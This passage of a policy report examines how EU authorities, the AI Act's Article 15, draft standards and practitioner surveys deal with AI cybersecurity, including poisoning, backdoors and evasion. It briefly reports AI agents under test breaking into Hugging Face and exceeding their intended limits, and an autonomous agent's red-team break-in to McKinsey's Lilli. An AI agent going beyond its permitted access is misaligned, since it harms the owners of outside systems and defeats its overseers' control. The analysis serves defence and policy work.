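Polemi and Praça sent the questionnaire to authorities that deal with cybersecurity, AI or both. They received 10 replies, which they treat as the answers of 10 Member States. The 30 questions cover five policy areas that also appear in national AI strategies. (The report says that 14 questions were mandatory, but its charts mark 19 that way.)

| Policy area | Questions | Subject | Most concrete answer |
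|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 6 | Education, awareness and training | Two states give guidance on security and risk over an AI system's life |
| From the lab to the market | 7 | Research, testing and help for companies | Three states offer test platforms, none of them specific to AI |
| Networking | 9 | Incidents, shared warnings and oversight | One state requires a register of AI systems |
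| Infrastructure | 2 | Security of the systems around the AI | One state publishes criteria for assessing cloud security, including for AI |
| Regulation | 6 | Data quality, audits, certification and product rules | One state makes public bodies assess an AI system's impact before first use |

The two states with guidance had done the most to give advice. A webinar on one of their reports reached more than 500 people, and one state offered a tool for organisations to assess their own AI security. No state reported a course module on AI security or a cybersecurity exercise that dealt with AI.

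The register was the strictest requirement any authority reported. Every public body and every medium-sized or large company that operated AI in that state had to list its AI systems and the measures it took to use them safely. An inspector can ask to see such a list, and an organisation has to find out which AI systems it has before it can write one.

None of the authorities had security metrics that AI developers must use, required risk assessments to be updated as a system changes, or had auditors or certifiers for AI security. When Polemi and Praça asked how authorities checked that AI products met security requirements, one state said outside companies did this, and the others reported nothing. Most states weren't informing companies about these requirements and expected the AI Act to show them how to do so.

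Three states said AI incidents go through the ordinary procedures for reporting cybersecurity incidents. This fits the framework's view of AI as one more asset in an organisation's infrastructure. These procedures work well for a stolen database, but a radiologist who notices that a model has started to miss fractures may not think of it as a cybersecurity incident. One state said it had no AI incidents on record.

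### What ten replies can support

The survey is good evidence that at least two states had guidance on AI security in 2023 and at least one had a register, but poor evidence of how common either was. If the 10 replies came from 10 different states, 17 states are missing, so the number with guidance could be anywhere from two to 19.

The answers of "none" are also weaker than they look. Suppose that five of the 27 states did require AI-specific metrics. A random sample of 10 states would miss all five with this probability:

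(22 choose 10) / (27 choose 10) ≈ 0.08

So even a random sample could fairly easily have missed five states, and this sample wasn't random, since the authorities chose whether to reply. Authorities with measures to report were probably more likely to answer, which would make the 10 look better prepared than the rest. If so, the conclusion that readiness was low is more reliable than the individual numbers. But "nothing reported" can also mean that the respondent worked for an AI authority and didn't know what the country's cybersecurity agency was doing.

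Readiness was low partly because the AI Act was still a proposal. Many questions were about what authorities "impose" or "require", and most authorities had no AI law to enforce.

The survey doesn't show whether the framework is any good. Polemi and Praça based the questions on the framework's own concepts, so an authority that doesn't demand dynamic risk assessments may be behind, or it may have decided that they aren't worth the trouble. Polemi and Praça didn't ask the authorities whether the three layers made sense, and the authorities could hardly have put the framework into practice before ENISA published it. The survey also didn't cover what hospitals or electricity suppliers did.

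Polemi and Praça recommended repeating the survey periodically. A second round would be most useful if the same authorities answered the same questions, because otherwise an apparent improvement might only mean that better-prepared states had joined.

### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems are in Article 15. Such a system must be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its use, outputs or performance. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, has to choose solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of problem:

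- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates ready-made components used in training;
- evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- flaws in the model itself.

Layer II covers most of the same topics as the Act, but the Act also names ready-made components, such as the downloaded network in ENISA's medical study, and covers what happens after an attack as well as prevention. The Commission's 2021 proposal already mentioned data poisoning, adversarial examples and model flaws, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the framework influenced the law.

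Neither of ENISA's two invented systems would clearly have to comply, because both may fall outside the high-risk category.

### When the duties start

No authority can enforce Article 15 yet. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a week before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

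The European Union said the main reasons for the delay were that standards and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities. In 2023, Polemi and Praça had predicted that standards would be late, and their survey had found authorities unprepared. So the survey's general conclusion has held up rather well, despite the small sample.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If the maker of the fracture tool sells its first copy in July 2028 and a competitor launches a similar tool in September, only the competitor has to comply with Article 15. The first maker also has a reason to avoid redesigning its tool, even if a new design would resist attacks better.

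According to the European Parliament, the Act's bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, and most of its remaining rules in August 2026. Bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. An authority can now act against a banned system, but under the Act it can't yet penalise the maker of a diagnostic tool for failing to protect its training data.

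### Who will enforce them

Each Member State had to name at least two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A *market surveillance authority* supervises AI systems and enforces the rules. A *notifying authority* designates the outside bodies that assess systems before they go on sale.

Many states missed the deadline. Ireland was one of the few that were ready, with about 15 authorities by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025). In June 2026, the tracking website artificialintelligenceact.eu listed nine states with both kinds of authority, 12 that had made partial progress, such as a draft law or a single authority, and six that had named none.

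States with several market surveillance authorities must also choose one as a single point of contact. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 contact points on the Commission's list in March. The list, on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, contained these entries in April:

| State | Contact point |
|---|---|
| Cyprus | Communications regulator |
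| Ireland | Minister for enterprise |
| Italy | National cybersecurity agency |
| Latvia | Consumer protection agency |
| Lithuania | Communications regulator |
| Luxembourg (pending) | Data protection authority |
| Slovenia (pending) | Communications regulator |
| Spain (pending) | AI supervision agency |

Germany wasn't on the list then, but its federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has since described the role of the country's contact point on its *Single Point of Contact* page.

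Only Italy's contact point is a cybersecurity agency. This is understandable, since the Act also covers discrimination, transparency and product safety, and a contact point can pass a case to specialists. Each country will still need someone who can judge a defence against poisoning, and in 2023 none of the 10 states in the survey reported having auditors for this.

The authorities' new powers go well beyond those in the survey. They can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. If a clinic sold ENISA's osteoporosis model to other clinics, an inspector could obtain the training X-rays and have another radiologist check the labels, which would be one of the few ways to catch the dishonest radiologist in ENISA's scenario.

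### The standard that is still missing

Article 15 doesn't specify how many attacks a model must withstand, so providers need a technical standard to determine what is "appropriate". If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

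The cybersecurity standard is a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, dated May 2026. Under it, a provider first describes its system's circumstances and assets, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, chooses measures, tests them and documents the results. The draft has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems in Article 15.

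The CEN-CENELEC draft fills several gaps in the framework. It defines indirect prompt injection, and its definition of data poisoning includes false data that reach a finished model, which would cover the manipulated weather data in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The chapter on testing covers resistance to poisoning, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. CEN-CENELEC also promises objective criteria for deciding whether a measure is good enough. Neither the framework nor ETSI's EN 304 223 provides these, so they could be the draft's most useful contribution if they work in practice.

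If one of the draft's techniques isn't reasonably attainable, providers may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because a test like STRIP suits image classifiers but not electricity forecasts. However, a provider with a weak defence and a persuasive explanation might pass if the inspector doesn't understand the subject well enough to disagree.

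The draft went out for comment on 7 May, and the German standards body DIN (2026) accepted comments until 15 July. The planned publication date is 12 January 2027. CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the first round of consultation goes well, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next edition. If the cybersecurity draft takes this route, the first edition could contain errors that reviewers have already pointed out.

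The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission must check each published standard against the Act before citing it. Only one standard has passed this check so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July, and it covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work to comply with the Act. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard appears on schedule and its citation also takes three months, providers could rely on it from about mid-April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk duties start.

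The process for developing these standards has also drawn criticism. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, raised the matter with the Commission in November. The process matters because a standard written largely by outside bodies can determine in practice what the law requires.

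### ENISA's work on certification

In 2023, evaluators had no agreed way to certify an AI model's security. By January 2025, ENISA was studying whether such certification was feasible. In ENISA's slides *AI and cybersecurity*, Pascu (2025) stressed that the study wasn't a certification scheme.

The preliminary results favoured building on existing work. ENISA could add AI-specific controls to EUCC, the EU certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, and to EUCS, its planned scheme for cloud services. The radiology practice's cloud provider could then hold a certificate that also covered some risks to the model. Evaluators would still need new standards for testing machine learning, and organisations would need guidelines for assessing the risks of particular systems.

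Retraining is a serious obstacle to certification. If a medical practice gets a certificate in March and retrains its model on new X-rays in April, the version the evaluator tested is no longer in use. Pascu also noted that use cases differ in their legal requirements, threats and operating environments, so one set of checks may not suit both a hospital and a power grid.

ENISA planned to publish the study and invite comments in early 2025. The study's approach is close to the framework's. It starts with certification for ordinary technology, adds what is specific to AI and then accounts for the use case.

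### Do the new duties follow the three layers?

EU law divides the subject roughly as the framework does, but across separate laws. Article 15 and the draft standard mostly correspond to Layer II. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges that an AI system's security depends on the infrastructure beneath it, but leaves conventional security out of the draft's scope. An annex recommends including AI in an organisation's general security management, but following it is optional. The duties in Layer I come from laws such as NIS 2, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act.

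One new provision links the first two layers. A high-risk AI system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity has to cover those requirements, so strong passwords and regular updates alone shouldn't be enough. Manufacturers taking this route still have few standards to use, since the first one for the Cyber Resilience Act came out only on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

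Layer III has no equivalent in the draft standard, which DIN's *prEN 18282* (2026) describes as not specific to any sector. Sectors such as medical devices and electricity have their own rules, and some sector rules may eventually replace parts of the AI Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, so that providers can skip the matching duties in the Act, which could include those in Article 15. The European Union has gone further for machinery and told the Commission to write the requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules. Sector rules can therefore take the place of the second layer in law, although sector practices only add to the other two layers in ENISA's framework.

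EU law also does not follow the framework's order, in which one organisation works through all three layers. The supplier of the fracture tool may answer to one authority for the model, while the hospital answers to another for its network. If the hospital's staff label X-rays that the supplier uses for retraining, each authority could inspect only the part it oversees and assume the other had checked who can change the labels.

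## What practitioners report and what incidents show

Polemi and Praça tell organisations to secure their ordinary infrastructure first and then add protection for the AI. This order makes sense if most problems with AI systems start with an ordinary weakness, such as a stolen password or an unpatched server. Surveys of people who build these systems and records of real attacks can partly test whether they do.

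### What 139 practitioners had seen

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, which Polemi and Praça cite, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with AI. They recruited participants first from their own contacts and then by sending direct messages to members of online machine learning communities. Healthcare was the largest field, with 12.9% of participants.

In their questionnaire, Grosse and colleagues asked whether participants had experienced a "circumvention" of their AI-based workflows, products or systems, a term broad enough to cover almost any breach. Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. The table groups their descriptions as Grosse and colleagues did and adds the ENISA layer whose practices would probably have mattered most.

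| What participants described | Number | Example | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 (2.1%) | Users who spammed a system to improve their job search | II |
| Poisoning | 2 (1.4%) | Workers who sabotaged the labelling of training data | II |
| Data breach | 6 (4.3%) | Someone gained access to data they shouldn't have seen | Probably I |
| Other ordinary attacks | 4 (2.8%) | Intruders who used a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency | I |
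| Unclear | 9 (6.5%) | "No details" | Unknown |

Ten of the 15 descriptions clear enough to assign to a layer belong in Layer I. Some of the other five are doubtful. Two of the three evasion reports described self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

Participants listed their most pressing security challenges before the questionnaire mentioned any particular attack. Data concerns came up most often, with 52 mentions, though many of those answers were too vague to classify. Ordinary security problems came up 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times.

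But one of the two poisoning reports fits poorly with the framework's order. Employees of a partner company who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. They closely resemble ENISA's hypothetical radiologist, who mislabels X-rays for fear of losing work to AI. Access rules wouldn't have stopped the employees or the radiologist, but a second person checking the labels might have.

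Five reports from 139 people (3.6%) are too few for a precise estimate. Even with a random sample, the true share could be from about 1% to 8%, and this sample wasn't random. It included 35 academics without industry experience, which may have lowered the figure. Nine other people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, hadn't come across the topic or didn't think it was relevant to their field, and their absence may have raised it. The question also didn't specify a period, so 3.6% isn't an annual rate.

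### What outsiders can reach

Whether an attacker can poison or evade a model depends partly on what the owner lets outsiders touch. In a second survey, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners about this between April and July 2023:

- 71.6% said outsiders couldn't reach their training data.
- 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the inputs to the finished model, which is what an attacker needs to plant and then trigger a backdoor directly.
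- 34.6% had a model that outsiders could try to evade without seeing inside it.
- 48.1% took a model from someone else and trained it further on their own data.

The first two figures support putting ordinary security first. If outsiders can't reach the data, they have to break in, and passwords, updates and monitoring make that harder. Grosse and colleagues also found that research on poisoning often overestimates how much of the training data an attacker can alter. Of 16 research papers in an existing review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10–30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of participants took that share of their data from public sources.

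The last two figures are a reason to start on Layer II early. An outsider who is allowed to send images to a model doesn't need to steal a password to attack it, and a downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. The radiology practice in ENISA's medical imaging study builds on a downloaded model. Some owners who kept their training data closed had collected much of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it beforehand.

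The order in which an organisation should work on the layers depends on how it uses AI. A hospital that runs a model on its own network and accepts images only from its own scanners can safely give most of its early effort to Layer I. A company that offers a public image classifier built on a downloaded network should work on Layers I and II from the start.

### How well practitioners know the attacks

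*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Grosse and Biggio, 2022) describes interviews in which practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. They also thought about the security of a whole workflow, whereas most research concerns a single model. The confusion is a good reason to describe AI-specific attacks separately, as Layer II does, and the focus on whole workflows fits the framework well.

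*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% hadn't heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned. Practitioners who don't know about these attacks are unlikely to look for poisoned data unless a checklist or a colleague prompts them to.

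Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. They concluded that people with a background in cybersecurity worried more about attacks on machine learning, and that a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This would support Polemi and Praça's call for security experts and data scientists to work together.

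The evidence is thin, though. Kakkad and colleagues ran six statistical tests on 12 people, apparently without correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.008 for each result. The two cybersecurity results, at 0.017 and 0.035, would not meet that threshold. Only the link with work experience in privacy, at 0.001, would meet it, and the paper's text contradicts its table on that result.

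### Attacks on a health service and a power grid

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier and new reports of 32 AI security incidents to learn more about their causes. Many happened because an organisation hadn't followed good security or privacy practice, which fairly directly supports putting Layer I first. For attacks aimed at the AI itself, Grosse and colleagues thought access control might help somewhat but found little research on what good practice would be.

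In 2021, the criminal group Conti attacked Ireland's Health Service Executive with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Conti handed over the key after the case drew international attention, but the health service still took months to return to normal. Brendan Kelly, a radiologist in Dublin who researches AI, had no access to research data for over 16 weeks, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI specialists strive to minimize cybersecurity risks*.

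Kelly's work stopped because the hospital's own systems were down, which didn't require an attack on an AI model. The practices that would have helped, namely offline backups, separate networks and a rehearsed recovery plan, all belong in Layer I. Kelly now sees federated learning as important for the future, but it wouldn't have helped while those systems were down.

The case also casts doubt on the low priority that ENISA's medical study gives availability. The study assumes that the service returns within a few days, and a radiologist can manage without a model for that long. But a practice that lost access to its databases for 16 weeks couldn't have retrained its model or checked the model's performance on recent patients during that time.

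The best-known attack on a power grid also began with ordinary weaknesses. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours. They sent staff phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a harmful file or giving away a password), stole login details and used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations. Better protection for remote logins would have made the attack harder.

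Layer III matters in this case too, because the companies restored power by sending staff to operate switches by hand, and a general security standard wouldn't require an electricity company to keep people who can do that. But no AI-specific control would have made a difference, and intruders who can switch off a substation directly have little reason to spend months poisoning a demand forecast.

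Citing earlier studies, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that attackers in general overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks designed for a particular model. They still recommend preparing for attacks on AI, because the harm could be large and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could increase it.

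### ENISA's record of 2025

Ordinary attacks are common in ENISA's own figures. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ENISA's *Threat Landscape 2026* covers 8,257 incidents from 2025. ENISA (2026) classed 51.3% as distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or service with traffic until it stops responding, and 39.5% as unauthorised access. Public administration was the most affected sector, with 31.8% of incidents. Finance came fifth with 5.6%, or about 460 incidents, so health and energy can each have had no more than that.

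A DDoS attack threatens availability, the aim that ENISA rated lowest in both scenario studies. Unauthorised access is more serious for the radiology practice and the electricity supplier because an intruder could alter images, labels or forecasts. Both types of attack belong in Layer I.

Suppliers were another common weakness. Pogorelec describes a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT company that affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities. The radiology practice in ENISA's medical imaging study rents its server, so it would be exposed in the same way, however careful its own staff were. Sending the cloud provider a security questionnaire, as the practice does, would help, but the practice would also need a copy of its data somewhere else.

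AI appears in the summary of the landscape mainly as a tool for attackers, and ENISA reports that criminals, state-linked groups and people who spread disinformation all used it. In November, ENISA warned that AI was also shortening the time before attackers exploit a weakness, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026) links the newest models to a faster cycle of finding and fixing flaws. This faster pace makes Layer I more urgent, and monthly updates may now be too slow for a hospital.

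### When AI systems are the intruders

According to DZone, the security startup CodeWall used an autonomous AI agent to attack Lilli, an internal AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey, in a February 2026 test. The agent had no password or inside knowledge, but within two hours it could read and change Lilli's main database. CodeWall reported access to 46.5 million chat messages. The company had an interest in a dramatic result. Although the target was an AI system, the failure was an ordinary one that let an outsider write to a database.

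In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pustozerova and colleagues cite this incident and one involving Anthropic as cases of agents going beyond their intended limits and gaining unauthorised access to outside systems.

The framework treats AI as an asset to protect, so it covers only Hugging Face's side of this incident. For Hugging Face, the agents were intruders like any others, and Layer I applies as usual. OpenAI, however, had to protect other people's systems from its own AI. Pustozerova and colleagues call Hugging Face's kind of problem security and OpenAI's kind safety, and point out that reports on the two need different information.

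Network isolation, narrow permissions and monitoring can contain an AI agent as well as keep attackers out, but only if someone plans for that. An organisation that follows Layer I would ask who might attack its AI system. If the system is an agent that can run commands or send messages, the organisation also needs to ask what the agent could reach if it ignored its instructions. This question does not arise in ENISA's two scenarios, because their models only return numbers.

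### What incident data leave out

All these records depend on somebody noticing an attack. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how likely they would be to notice one, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50, which suggested people were guessing, so the researchers didn't use them.

This uncertainty has a large effect on any estimate. If victims notice a share *d* of attacks, then roughly:

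true rate = reported rate / d

In the 2022 survey, 3.6% of participants reported evasion or poisoning. If practitioners notice half of such attacks, the true figure is about 7%. If they notice one in ten, it is 36%. They notice nearly all ransomware attacks because the attackers demand money, but they may notice almost no careful poisoning attacks. This difference could partly explain why ordinary attacks appear to dominate.

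The AI Act requires organisations to keep certain logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period could end before anyone recognises a slowly developing attack, so logs may not be enough to show what happened.

Victims also keep quiet about attacks they do notice. ENISA's *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape* draws on incidents from open sources and anonymised information from Member States and partner organisations. Open sources favour attacks that the attackers publicise. Activists boast about the websites they take down, and ransomware gangs publish victims' names to put pressure on them, but someone who has secretly copied a model has no reason to reveal it. ENISA's main categories are cybercrime, state-linked activity, information manipulation, hacktivism and vulnerabilities, with no separate category for attacks on AI.

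Databases devoted to AI have other gaps. The AI Incident Database held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it mostly covers harm that didn't involve an attacker. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections, and they later updated the figures to June 2025. Most relied on public material such as news reports and research papers. Only one used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries.

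Bieringer and colleagues also explain why the usual system for reporting software flaws works badly for AI. A researcher who finds a flaw in a widely used program can describe the faulty code, and others can check it. But to reproduce an attack on a hospital's model, others might need the model and its training data, which the hospital can't share. Forms for reporting AI harm can also overlook attackers. One draft standard builds on a form with 29 fields, none of which is about the attacker. Bieringer and colleagues want an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents.

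More reports alone wouldn't show whether the framework's order works, because incident records have no comparison group. Suppose 80 of 100 hospitals that suffered a break-in had no second check at login. If 80% of all hospitals also lack that check, the victims are no different from the rest, so the figure isn't evidence for adding one.

Comparing organisations by the number of controls they use can also mislead. In the 2022 survey, Grosse and colleagues found that past exposure to threats helped predict how many protective measures an organisation had, presumably because victims add measures after an attack. A simple comparison could then show more past attacks at better-protected organisations, making the controls look harmful. To avoid this, researchers would have to record each organisation's controls first, then count attacks over the following years, and keep organisations that suffered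 none in the data.
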